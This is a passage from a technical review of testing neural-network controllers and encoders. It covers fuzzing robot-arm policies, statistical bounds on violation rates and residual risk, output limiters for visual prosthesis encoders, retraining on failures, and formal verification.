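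CPSFuzz also scored best on the measure that guided it. Random changes of speed caused a crash 84% of the time, so many of the crashes may be due to the fuzzer rather than the controller. Running a second controller under the same changes would help separate the first controller's faults from races that no controller could have finished.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

The robot-arm models in VLATest and its successors all take images and an instruction such as "pick up the Pepsi can", so a test consists of a scene and an instruction. VLATest, by Wang and colleagues, varies ten properties of the scene, including the type and position of the target object, the number of other objects, the lighting and the camera's position. It generated 18,604 scenes and tested seven models on four tasks.

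The best model picked up the right object in 34.4% of scenes, and no model succeeded in more than 2.3% of scenes when it had to put one object on top of or inside another. These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how well current robots perform.

The tests of small changes are more informative for fuzzing. Wang and colleagues repeated the 1,434 successful runs with altered lighting, from a twentieth to twenty times the normal brightness, and 61% still succeeded. When they instead moved the camera by up to 5 cm and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, 34% did. A camera mount can easily shift that much in ordinary use, so these failures matter more than ones that require an extreme change.

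VLATest uses trajectory coverage only to judge its tests afterwards. Wang and colleagues adapted it to count the positions on the table that the target object had occupied. Ten scenes covered about 10% of the positions, 100 scenes covered 62% to 66%, and 1,000 scenes covered all of them. They took this as a sign that the tests were sufficient. But the measure would also reach 100% if every scene had the same object, lighting and camera position, and their own results show how much lighting and camera position matter.

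*FATE-VLA*, which Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) released in June 2026, replaces random scenes with a search for failures. After each test, it trains a simple classifier on all the scenes so far to predict which new ones will make the robot fail. One version then gives each candidate scene the score

α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from the nearest tested scene).

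The distance is scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α starts near 0 and rises to at most 0.85, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures. Another version sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the classifier predicts will fail.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four models on picking up an object, with 200 scenes per campaign and ten repetitions. The table gives the share of scenes in which the robot failed:

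| Model | Random scenes | Distance only | Best version with failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4% to 34.7% because the search had learned to pick hard scenes, not because the robot had become worse. The lower figure therefore does not estimate how often the robot would fail in use.

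Choosing scenes for their distance from earlier ones, without predicting failure, added at most 1.5 percentage points. Trajectory coverage did not distinguish the methods either. On GR00T-N1.6, it was about 86% for random scenes, for distance alone and for the version that found the most failures. As with the updated MDPFuzz, information about how close a test came to failure was far more useful than information about how new the test was. The best version's failing runs covered slightly more positions than those from random scenes, so it was not simply repeating one failure.

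Kanwal and colleagues don't describe checking whether another policy could succeed in the scenes where one failed. All the objects lay within a fixed workspace, but the classifier could still have learned to choose positions where the arm can't grip them. They had four models, so they could run each failing scene on the other three.

Both studies count failed tasks, which are not the same as safety violations. An arm that stops short of the can has failed without endangering anyone, and a robot can also complete its task unsafely. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robot tasks, such as delaying commands to one arm or releasing an object before the other arm was ready to take it. They recorded 82 valid runs in which the robot completed its task despite a detected safety violation. VLATest and FATE-VLA would have counted runs like these as successes. A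 fuzzer for robot safety needs to check safety limits at every step of the run, such as a maximum contact force or a minimum distance from a person.

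## What the number of violations says about risk

A fuzzing campaign produces a list of violations, which may be empty. One saved image can prove that a violation exists. Fuzzing alone can't prove that violations are rare in use or that none exist, however long it runs.

Running the saved image through the encoder again and getting the same unsafe output proves that a violation exists for the tested model, user settings and limit. An output only slightly over the limit also needs a check on the real hardware. Downing and colleagues ran their encoders in mixed precision, which stores some numbers with fewer digits to save time. An output 0.05% over a limit might fall below it when the implant's own processor rounds the numbers differently, but an output 20% over will not.

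The claim that no violation exists covers every possible image. Even at 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, too many to test. Downing and colleagues found no retinal stimulus that broke the limit on active electrodes, but their fuzzer may have missed one. Ruling that out would require a guarantee about all inputs, such as one from formal verification.

### What a clean run of ordinary images shows

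Random sampling can help show whether violations are rare in use. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 independent images from the conditions in which people will use the implant, and none of them causes a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.03% and smaller when p is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. For n such tests without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n.

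At an assumed 20 images a second, an encoder processes 72,000 images an hour, so the upper bound of 0.03% allows about 22 violations an hour. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 images are too few to show it.

| Independent images without a violation | Violations still allowed, at 20 images a second |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 an hour |
| 1 million | about 2 per eight-hour day |
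| 1 billion | about 6 in ten years of eight-hour days |
| 6.3 billion | 1 in ten years of eight-hour days |

The last row comes from the number of images in ten years of use, which is 3,650 × 8 × 3,600 × 20, or 2.1 billion. To support a claim of fewer than one expected violation in that time, the tester needs three times as many clean images. Even one violation per user in ten years would mean about 100 a year among 1,000 users. (The implant's firmware might block the unsafe stimuli, so these are not counts of injuries.)

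Collecting the images is harder than processing them. At 500 images a second, a speed that Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer reached on small pictures, one processor would get through 6.3 billion images in about five months. Recording that many camera frames would take thirty years of eight-hour days. The frames also have to be independent, and two taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture.

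Counting whole scenes instead of frames would make independence more plausible, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of footage needed. A claim that violations happen at most once every ten years on average would still require about thirty years of footage without a violation. A thousand volunteers could record that much in 11 days, but their recordings would miss seasonal changes.

The bound also applies only to images like those in the sample. The retinal encoder produced no impossible pulses on 10,000 ordinary test images, but those images were probably handwritten digits, so this result is only weak evidence of how the encoder would behave on images of streets and kitchens.

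Systems that must almost never fail need far more testing. Showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, for example, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish such low rates because it would take too long. They found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from past ones, do not avoid the problem.

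Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the need for an enormous test either. Suppose two encoders each fail on one image in 100,000. If they failed independently, both would fail on one image in 10 billion. But if both have trouble with overexposed pictures, they may fail together far more often, and measuring how often would again require an enormous test.

This argument is about very low failure rates, and testing can still support weaker claims. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. If a designer would accept two violations a day because the firmware blocks them, a million representative images would be enough.

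### Why a fuzzing count is not a rate

It is tempting to divide the number of violations in a campaign by the number of tests and treat the result as a failure rate. The result depends as much on the fuzzer as on the encoder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that camera images fall into three conditions:

| Condition | Share of use | Share of fuzzing tests | Violation rate within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
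| Ordinary indoor light | 90% | 20% | 0.001% |
| Bright sun | 9.9% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Direct glare | 0.1% | 50% | 10% |

The violation rate would be about 5% in the fuzzing campaign and about 0.02% in use, or roughly 240 times lower. A campaign could also understate the rate in use, if the encoder had trouble with an ordinary kitchen while the fuzzer spent most of its time on strange images that happened to be safe.

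Coverage guidance makes the gap between the number of violations and the risk hard to predict, because each result changes which images the fuzzer tries next. Near-copies of one violating image also inflate the count. Grouping similar violations gives a better idea of how many faults there are, but it doesn't show how often a user would encounter any of them.

Before comparing fuzzers for policies, Kang and colleagues measured each policy's failure rate on 1,000 randomly generated configurations. The BipedalWalker policy failed in 1.6% of them, whereas valid crashes made up 3.3% of the tests that the updated MDPFuzz later ran on the same policy. Even the random figure is imprecise, since 16 failures in 1,000 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 0.9% to 2.6%.

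A random sample represents only the distribution it was drawn from. Kang and colleagues used a generator to produce their configurations, rather than a record of where walking robots go. Similarly, the 0.5% failure rate that Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found for Lunar Lander applies to the range of starts they tested, and real landings might begin mostly in an easy or a hard part of that range.

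### Getting from violations to rates

To estimate how often violations will occur in use, a tester needs an operational profile, which describes the inputs a system will receive and how often each kind will occur. For a visual prosthesis, this could be camera footage from many wearers, recorded in different homes, streets, seasons and lighting. The tester would then draw images from the footage at random. The sample should include frames with a covered lens or a camera fault as often as they occur in use.

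If the tester has only fuzzing results, importance weighting could in theory correct them. Let p(x) be the probability of image x in use and q(x) the probability that the fuzzer generates it. With v(x) = 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe output, the estimated rate over n tests is

(1/n) × Σ v(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

When violations are weighted to estimate risk, one that the fuzzer generates 100 times as often as the camera would counts as a hundredth of a violation. But nobody knows how likely the camera is to produce a particular photograph. The probability that the fuzzer generates it is also hard to calculate, because the same picture can arise from several seeds and series of alterations, and the probability changes whenever the pool of seeds does. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a research roadmap, suggests Horvitz–Thompson weighting, a related method from survey statistics, as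 a model for correcting for this adaptive selection. That method also requires the tester to know how likely each test was to be selected.

Weighting cannot account for images that the fuzzer never makes. If its alterations cannot imitate rain on the lens, then q is zero for those images and the estimate leaves out any violations they cause. A few very large weights can also make the estimate unstable, because one violation with a weight of 5,000 would contribute as much as 5,000 violations with a weight of 1.

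Weighting is more practical for a few measured conditions than for whole images. Suppose recordings show a head tilt of more than 20 degrees in 1% of frames, while the tester simulates such tilts in 40% of tests. Each of those tests gets a weight of 1/40. This works if the tester fixes the 40% in advance and samples the scenes, lighting and exact angles as they occur in use, but not if a coverage-guided fuzzer chooses them.

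A simpler approach is to use fuzzing to find the cause of a violation and then use recordings to measure how common it is. If fuzzing showed that glare overloads the electrodes, the tester could count the frames with glare in the recordings and run them through the encoder. The tester should also sample the rest of the footage, because glare may not be the only cause. After fixing the encoder, the tester needs new recordings, because a clean result on the images that guided the fix would understate the risk.

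### Estimating what the fuzzer has yet to find

A fuzzing campaign's results contain some information about what it has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. Each test is an insect, and the behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the program, is its species. If many species have turned up only once, the ecologist has probably missed many more.

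The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing helped develop while breaking Enigma codes, puts a number on this. If f₁ is the number of species that have appeared in exactly one of n tests, the probability that the next test will reveal a new species is about

U = f₁/n.

Any of the n tests, had it been run last, would have revealed a new species only if no other test belonged to that species. This is true of f₁ of them.

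Böhme illustrated the method by running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million tests, 447 paths had appeared only once, so U was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million tests, there were 95 such paths, and U had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crash. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, Böhme treats U as an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next test would cause a crash.

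The bound covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and it requires that the probability of each species not change much during the campaign. If these conditions held exactly, the 3/n rule would give a tighter bound without counting species. For the 24-hour campaign, it gives 0.024 in a million, about thirty times lower than U. The discovery rate is more useful when the conditions do not hold, because continuing discoveries show that the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

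Coverage-guided fuzzers break the condition that probabilities stay fixed. Suppose only a dark, rotated picture overloads an electrode, and each mutation makes one change. The fuzzer can't produce this picture until a dark mutant joins the original seeds in the pool and can be rotated. The chance of finding the violation therefore rises during the campaign, an effect known as adaptive bias.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. If a tester stops when the estimate falls below a chosen limit, the actual risk might not reach that limit until the campaign has run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed new estimators that account for adaptive bias. An earlier study by Böhme was more encouraging, as the estimates became more accurate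 in longer campaigns despite the bias. That study covered about eight months of total AFL running time on six programs.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be much too high, because one test may cover many pieces of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose hundredth test enters a long, unexplored section. The number of pieces of code seen only once (f₁) jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate f₁/n becomes 10.21. This can be read as the expected number of new pieces per test, but it is useless as a bound on a probability.

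An alternative to the Good–Turing estimate counts the tests that run at least one piece of code no other test runs. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. It was also more accurate on guided fuzzing, but its theory still assumes a fixed sampling distribution, so adaptive bias remains.

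### Applying the estimates to continuous outputs

A prosthesis encoder has the same problem because one test can fill many output bins. The first image fills 675 new bins, so the Good–Turing estimate after one test is 675, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme's method would give 1, which is at least valid.

The estimated chance of new behaviour also depends on how many bins the tester chooses. A tester might run 10,000 tests of a single electrode's current and find no violations. With ten wide bins, every occupied bin may contain hundreds of tests, in which case f₁ and the estimate are both zero. If the same results are sorted into extremely narrow bins, nearly every current has its own bin and the estimate is close to 1. Testers of ordinary programs face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to count lines, branches or paths, but the program's structure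 supplies those units.

An estimate of zero is especially misleading. Even if the 10,000 images were independent and came from the conditions in which the system is used, the 3/n rule would still give a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the violation rate. The tester should therefore report a confidence bound alongside any estimate based on bins.

The estimates also require the fuzzer to count how many tests reach each bin, including mutants that it discards. VO-KMOC and VO-KMVP currently record only whether a test has reached a bin, but a count would be easy to add. A harder problem is that the theory is for campaigns that have found no errors, and the prosthesis campaigns found many. The theory could still apply to a limit that no test has broken, such as the one on active electrodes in the retinal encoders.

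None of these methods uses the size of the outputs. A highest charge of 30% of the limit in 10,000 tests is more reassuring than one of 99%, but both count as runs with no violations. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) addresses a similar problem for fuzzers that compare a program's behaviour on similar inputs. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to estimate the risk of a larger difference than any seen so far.

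A tester could apply the same idea to the highest violation proportion on each image and estimate how often it would exceed 1. This would make better use of near misses. But it assumes that the most extreme proportions follow the same pattern as the other high ones, and a network may behave differently on an unfamiliar type of image. The estimate would also describe risk to patients only if the images came from the conditions of use.

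### Full coverage and when to stop

Species estimates can also predict the highest coverage that a fuzzer could reach, which would help a tester decide when to stop, but these predictions can be unreliable. In Böhme's example, the estimated total number of paths in libjpeg-turbo was about 6,400 after 12 hours. At 24 hours it was about 5,200, and AFL seemed to have found 98% of them. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated at 24 hours.

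*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, totalling more than a century of processor time. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of time, only one program showed a clear ceiling. All the estimators they tested predicted maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded.

Researchers have not settled whether waiting longer solves the problem. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test a proposed rule that a tester should trust the estimate once the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by the same group, reports that existing estimates are often inaccurate and unstable,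 and that choosing a statistical distribution that fits the data better does not help.

Full coverage would not show that the system is safe, even if the estimate of reachable coverage were perfect. A filled bin means that at least one image produced a value in that range. Another image could produce the same current with a longer pulse and exceed the charge limit.

Full VO-KMVP coverage would be evidence of danger. If the bins run from 0 to 2 times each limit, half of them lie above the limit and only violations can fill them, so a safe encoder could reach at most about 50% coverage. Low coverage doesn't prove that an encoder is safe, because the fuzzer may have searched badly.

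Coverage can still be a useful sign of how well a fuzzer is working. Böhme (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, reports that among ten fuzzers tested on 24 ordinary programs, the fuzzers that covered more code also tended to find more bugs. But this evidence is about code coverage, and it doesn't show that a program with high coverage has few bugs left.

### Comparing two models

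Violation counts are more informative when a tester compares two encoders under the same conditions. If two campaigns use the same seeds, alterations, limits and number of tests, and find 500 violations in the first encoder and 50,000 in the second, the second was much easier to break with that fuzzer. A designer can reasonably use this difference to decide which encoder to investigate or reject, as Downing and colleagues did with their nine encoders.

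The 100-fold difference in violations found doesn't mean that one encoder would cause 100 times as many violations in use. A guided fuzzer chooses new images based on each encoder's outputs, so it soon tests the two encoders on different images. It may also turn one early violation into thousands of near-copies for one encoder but not the other. Repeating the comparison with other seed sets would show how much of the gap comes from chance.

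The length of the campaign matters too. Liyanage and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-hour and 23-hour benchmarks of fuzzers agreed only moderately, so the best fuzzer after an hour could be the worst after a day. The ranking of two encoders could also change over time if one has a few faults that are easy to find and the other has many that are hard to find. Plotting the number of distinct violations over time would show such a change better than a single total.

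A tester can supplement the two campaigns by running a fixed set of images through both encoders. Suppose that, of 10,000 images, 80 make both encoders break a limit, 220 make only encoder A break one, and 20 make only encoder B break one. The encoders differ on 240 images, and B does better on 220 of them, which is strong evidence in B's favour. If the images were sampled independently from the conditions of use, the tester can also estimate the violation rates, at 3% for A and 1% for B. If the images come from an earlier fuzzing campaign against A, the comparison is biased towards B, because the fuzzer selected images that A handled badly.

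### What regulators ask for

Current US guidance treats fuzz testing as a security matter. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, contains nonbinding recommendations for manufacturers who want to bring a device to market. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the new version as a minor update to match the agency's quality management regulation. The FDA's recommended cybersecurity tests include fuzz testing, boundary analysis, attack surface analysis and code analysis. 24x7 Magazine lists the broader categories as checks of security requirements, tests of protections against known threats, vulnerability testing and penetration testing.

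These tests are meant to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A manufacturer might fuzz an implant's wireless link and the software that unpacks its camera images without checking whether the encoder respects the charge limit. Testing an encoder as Downing and colleagues did would add evidence about stimulation safety, which the FDA also considers, as its review of the Argus II shows. But under the cybersecurity guidance, a fuzzing campaign that finds no problems is not proof that stimulation is safe.

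IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, deals more directly with failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its highest safety level. Part 7 acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Probabilistic testing estimates reliability from inputs that match the conditions of use, so a coverage-guided campaign would not replace it.

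## Output limits, retraining and formal proof

Designers who learn of a violation can block it at the encoder's output, retrain the encoder, or try to prove that a limit holds over a range of images. For a visual prosthesis, blocking gives the strongest guarantee for the least work. All four safety limits depend only on the stimulation settings, so a short program after the encoder can correct any settings that break them, whatever the image.

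### A limiter for the prosthesis

Downing and colleagues don't describe such a program, but their four inequalities are enough to derive one. The limiter takes the settings for one image and changes them in four steps:

1. Shorten any pulse that doesn't fit. If an electrode's phase length p exceeds 500/f milliseconds, set it to 500/f.
2. Cap the charge. If an electrode's amplitude a exceeds ε₁/p, set it to ε₁/p, using the shortened p.
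3. Cap the number of active electrodes. If there are more than ε₃, keep the ε₃ strongest and switch off the rest.
4. Cap the total current. If the amplitudes still add up to more than ε₂, multiply all of them by ε₂ and divide by their sum.

Every pulse fits after step 1, and no later step changes a pulse's length or frequency. Steps 3 and 4 only lower amplitudes, so they can't raise the charge on any electrode, and step 4 can't switch an electrode back on. All four limits therefore hold at the end, for every possible image.

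For example, suppose three electrodes have the retinal charge limit of 0.628 µC and two invented limits: at most two active electrodes and at most 400 µA in total. Electrode A runs at 250 Hz and the others at 20 Hz.

| Stage | Electrode A | Electrode B | Electrode C | Limits still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output | 400 µA, 2.5 ms | 186 µA, 0.4 ms | 70 µA, 0.4 ms | all four |
| After step 1 | 400 µA, 2 ms | 186 µA, 0.4 ms | 70 µA, 0.4 ms | charge, electrodes, total |
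| After step 2 | 314 µA, 2 ms | 186 µA, 0.4 ms | 70 µA, 0.4 ms | electrodes, total |
| After step 3 | 314 µA, 2 ms | 186 µA, 0.4 ms | off | total |
| After step 4 | 251.2 µA, 2 ms | 148.8 µA, 0.4 ms | off | none |

Any other order would be just as safe, because no step raises a current or lengthens a pulse, but it could weaken the stimulus more than necessary. For example, scaling the currents before switching off electrode C would have left A at about 220 µA.

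The guarantee covers only these four limits, at the thresholds the designers chose. If the safe charge on the retina is half of 0.628 µC, the limiter will pass harmful pulses. It also does not limit the charge that builds up over a day.

Engineers can cap the speed of a robot's gripper in the same way. They can't do this for steering, because the safe range depends on the road ahead.

### What is left for fuzzing to find

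If the limiter works, a fuzzer that checks the final output will find no violations, however bad the encoder is. Checking the settings before the limiter changes them is more useful, as is measuring how much the limiter degrades the percept. If L is the limiter, F(M(x)) is the percept the encoder would have produced without it, and F(L(M(x))) is the one the user gets. The fuzzer can search for images that maximize the difference between the two. The designers would still need representative camera footage to find out how often the limiter acts in daily use.

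The limiter would remove only about 5% of the current from the earlier stimulus with 90 retinal electrodes at 70 µA. But a very bright picture might drive all 60 electrodes of the cortical array to 128 µA. With phases of 170 µs, the limiter would cap each electrode at 120 µA and then switch off 30 of them, so half of the phosphenes would disappear. The other 30 would carry exactly 3.6 mA, the limit on total current, so step 4 would change nothing. Step 3 needs a rule for ties because all the electrodes have the same current here. A program that simply kept the first 30 could blank one side of the array.

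The limiter also needs testing. Its code has ordinary branches, so AFL's code coverage works on it, and the fuzzer can generate stimulation settings directly instead of looking for images that produce them. It should try zero frequencies, negative currents and not-a-number (NaN) values. In standard floating-point arithmetic, any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so code that reduces the current only if it exceeds the cap would leave NaN unchanged. If the hardware delivers current in 10 µA increments, rounding to the nearest increment after step 4 could also add up to 0.5 mA across 100 electrodes, whereas rounding down would add none.

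Implant firmware already does something similar, and Downing and colleagues object that this hides unsafe encoders from the developers who could improve them. One could reply that an unsafe request doesn't injure the patient, because the electrodes deliver only the clipped output.

Firmware limits can prevent injury if the firmware works and enforces every limit that matters. But when the firmware drops an unsafe stimulus, it leaves a gap in the user's picture, perhaps while they are crossing a street in bright sun. An encoder that often exceeds the limits also leaves the firmware as the only protection, so a single firmware fault could cause harm. Developers can reveal these hidden violations by recording both the encoder's output and what the device delivered. A fuzzer can then compare encoders by how much the firmware has to change their output, and designers can choose one whose pictures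 stay mostly intact.

### Retraining on failures

Retraining changes the model itself but doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. Downing and colleagues compared encoders trained with different penalties, but they don't report retraining one on the images that caused violations. The best evidence on such retraining comes from classifiers and policies.

Vekariya and colleagues retrained their image classifiers on failures found by fuzzing, holding some back for testing. Average accuracy on the held-out images rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. On ordinary test images, accuracy fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

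The choice of held-out test images accounts for much of the gain. The fuzzer had saved these images because the original network got them wrong, so accuracy started at or near zero. Some were probably borderline cases, where almost any retraining might have changed the answer. The test images also came from the same campaigns as the retraining images and had the same kinds of alteration, so they can't show how the network handles other changes. Even on these familiar kinds of failure, the retrained network was wrong about one time in five.

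The result of retraining also depended on how widely the failures were spread across starting images. TensorFuzz's seed selection keeps returning to a few starting images, and retraining on the failures it found reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 points on CIFAR-100. An encoder retrained on a thousand versions of one kitchen might lose accuracy in the same way.

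Retraining on failures found by one method may not repair failures found by another. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, retraining on failures from gradient methods made classifiers less accurate on images altered by DeepHunter. The repair still failed when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, so its ability to rotate and blur images, which gradient methods lack, does not fully explain the result. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures from gradient methods either.

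Kang and colleagues tested repairs on the BipedalWalker policy, which receives state values rather than images. They combined 10,000 time steps from crashes with 90,000 from normal runs, gave the crash steps ten times the weight, and continued the policy's training. Then they ran the fuzzers again for 12 hours each. They also tried each repaired policy on their original 1,000 random configurations, 16 of which had defeated the unrepaired policy. The last two columns convert their percentages into counts:

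| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes, same fuzzer | Change in crashes, random testing | Failures in 1,000 configurations | New failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| Updated MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | 19 | 15 |

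When each fuzzer retested the policy repaired with the crashes it had found, QDFuzz had the largest drop in crashes, at 41.5%. However, random testing found 15% more crashes in that policy than before the repair. In the fixed set of configurations, the repair removed 12 of the original 16 failures and introduced 15 new ones. The other repairs removed 10 to 14 of the original failures and introduced 9 to 20. With counts this small, the differences between repairs could easily be due to chance, but every repair introduced new failures.

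A test set made only of old failures would miss all of these new ones, so a large gain on fuzzed images doesn't show that a model has few failures left. After retraining an encoder, the designers need to run the ordinary test set and new fuzzing campaigns on the new version, preferably with a different fuzzer and different seeds.

SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes, but its repair was the only one that reduced the number of crashes under all six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of its crashes.

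They also used the crashes to train monitors that use 25 consecutive steps to predict whether the robot will fall. A monitor trained on one fuzzer's crashes was usually more than 95% accurate on another's, and no monitor raised false alarms on more than 5.16% of the safe samples.

These figures may overstate how useful the monitors are in practice. Crashes made up 30% of the samples, though real crashes are much rarer. Each crash sample also ended at the moment of the crash, when the robot was probably already toppling. A 300-step run contains twelve 25-step windows. If each safe window had a 0.24% chance of a false alarm, a common rate in these results, and the windows were independent, about 28 of every 1,000 runs would end safely after a false alarm. At the original failure rate, 16 would end in a crash. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a robot that can stop safely at any moment,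 but a robot in mid-stride often can't.

### Proving a limit for every image in a region

A formal verifier can prove that a limit holds for every image in a region, including images that nobody has tested. A lower and an upper bound for each pixel usually define the region. The verifier works out what these bounds imply for the first layer of the network, then for each later layer through to the output.

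For example, a tiny encoder might have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Its output is a current of 100h₁ + 100h₂ µA, with a limit of 150 µA. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both neurons lie between 0 and 1, and the current can't exceed 200 µA. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the current stays within the limit. It includes the case where both neurons equal 1, which is impossible because one of them is zero whenever the other is positive.

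The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the region in two. Where x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ is zero and the current is at most 100 µA. Where x₁ is smaller, h₁ is zero and the current is again at most 100 µA. The two parts cover every pair of pixel values, so the limit holds for all of them.

Larger networks need the same two operations many times. The winner of the latest annual competition for these tools, α,β-CROWN, bounds each layer with linear functions, which preserve some of the relationships between neurons that simple ranges lose. It then splits the cases it can't settle, a method called branch and bound. The number of cases can double with every split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one set of 60,000 tasks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994, even with 1,000 seconds for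 each task. The image classifiers in these tasks had been specially trained to make such proofs possible.

### Charge, timing and the electrode count

The limit on total current suits a verifier because a sum is as easy to bound as any other layer. Charge is harder to bound because it is the product of current and phase length. If the phase length on an electrode can range from 0.4 to 2 ms and the current from 100 to 400 µA, the simplest upper bound on the charge is 2 ms × 400 µA = 0.8 µC, which is over the retinal limit. But the encoder may never combine its longest phase with its strongest current. If the verifier can show that the current stays below 300 µA whenever the phase is longer than 1.2 ms, the charge is at most 0.6 µC for long phases and 0.48 µC for short ones, which proves that it stays within the limit.

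The timing limit has the same difficulty, since 2p ≤ 1000/f is another way of writing p × f ≤ 500.

The electrode count is a step function because an electrode counts as active as soon as its current rises above zero. Suppose the bounds show that 90 retinal electrodes are certainly active, 115 are certainly off, and 20 could be either. The count could then be as high as 110, over the limit of 100, and determining whether it can actually exceed the limit by splitting could take up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. A designer could make this easier by having the encoder switch off very weak currents by a clear margin.

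Current tools can handle functions of both kinds. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, with safety checks built in as extra layers that include quadratic and trigonometric functions. Another uses traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons also apply a step function, outputting only +1 or −1. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets users write nonlinear limits directly. A tool that accepts a problem may still fail to solve it in time. No one appears to have published such a proof for a prosthesis encoder.

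The cortical encoder would be easier to start with because it varies only the currents, so only the electrode count needs special treatment. But fuzzing has already found violations in this encoder, and no verifier can prove that a limit holds over a region that contains a violation.

### How much a proof covers

A proof can cover far more images than any fuzzer could run and still miss almost everything a camera might see. If each pixel in a 28 × 28 picture may change by at most one grey level, the proof covers about 10³⁷⁴ images, which is only one in 10¹⁵¹⁴ of all possible pictures of that size. Two successive frames from a moving camera could easily differ by more than this, so a proof for one frame would not cover the other.

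Some of the competition's problems use camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In MetaRoom, a set of indoor object-recognition problems, the camera moves by about 10 micrometres or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. In the VLATest robot experiments, the camera shifted by up to 5 cm, about 5,000 times as far.

An image generator can extend a proof to more varied scenes. In one set of verification problems, a trained generator feeds images to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a continuous range of positions without treating each pixel separately. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it excludes wet runways if the generator cannot produce them.

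Proofs about behaviour over time are possible for small systems. In another set of problems, which covers control tasks with two to six state variables, the goal is to prove that a system starting in a certified safe set will stay there. The network under test includes a model of how the system moves, so the proof is only as reliable as that model. Most robot-arm policies are far larger than these systems. OpenVLA-7b has about seven billion parameters, while the competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000.

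For an encoder, one could try to treat the full range of pixel values, from black to white, as a single region. The bounds would probably be much too loose to prove anything about the encoder alone. Attaching the limiter makes the proof easy, because the four steps enforce the limits on any valid settings and the verifier can ignore the network.

### Using a fuzzer and a verifier together

Verifiers are most useful where the limiter can't help, such as in proving that a small change in the picture won't change a steering value too much. Fuzzing makes them more efficient because a single counterexample settles the question for a region, and finding one often takes much less computation than attempting a proof. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, therefore begins by running a fixed number of simulated inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the limit. Zhang and Sui's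 batch fuzzer uses the same kind of specification as these verifiers, so it can search for counterexamples to the same property being verified.

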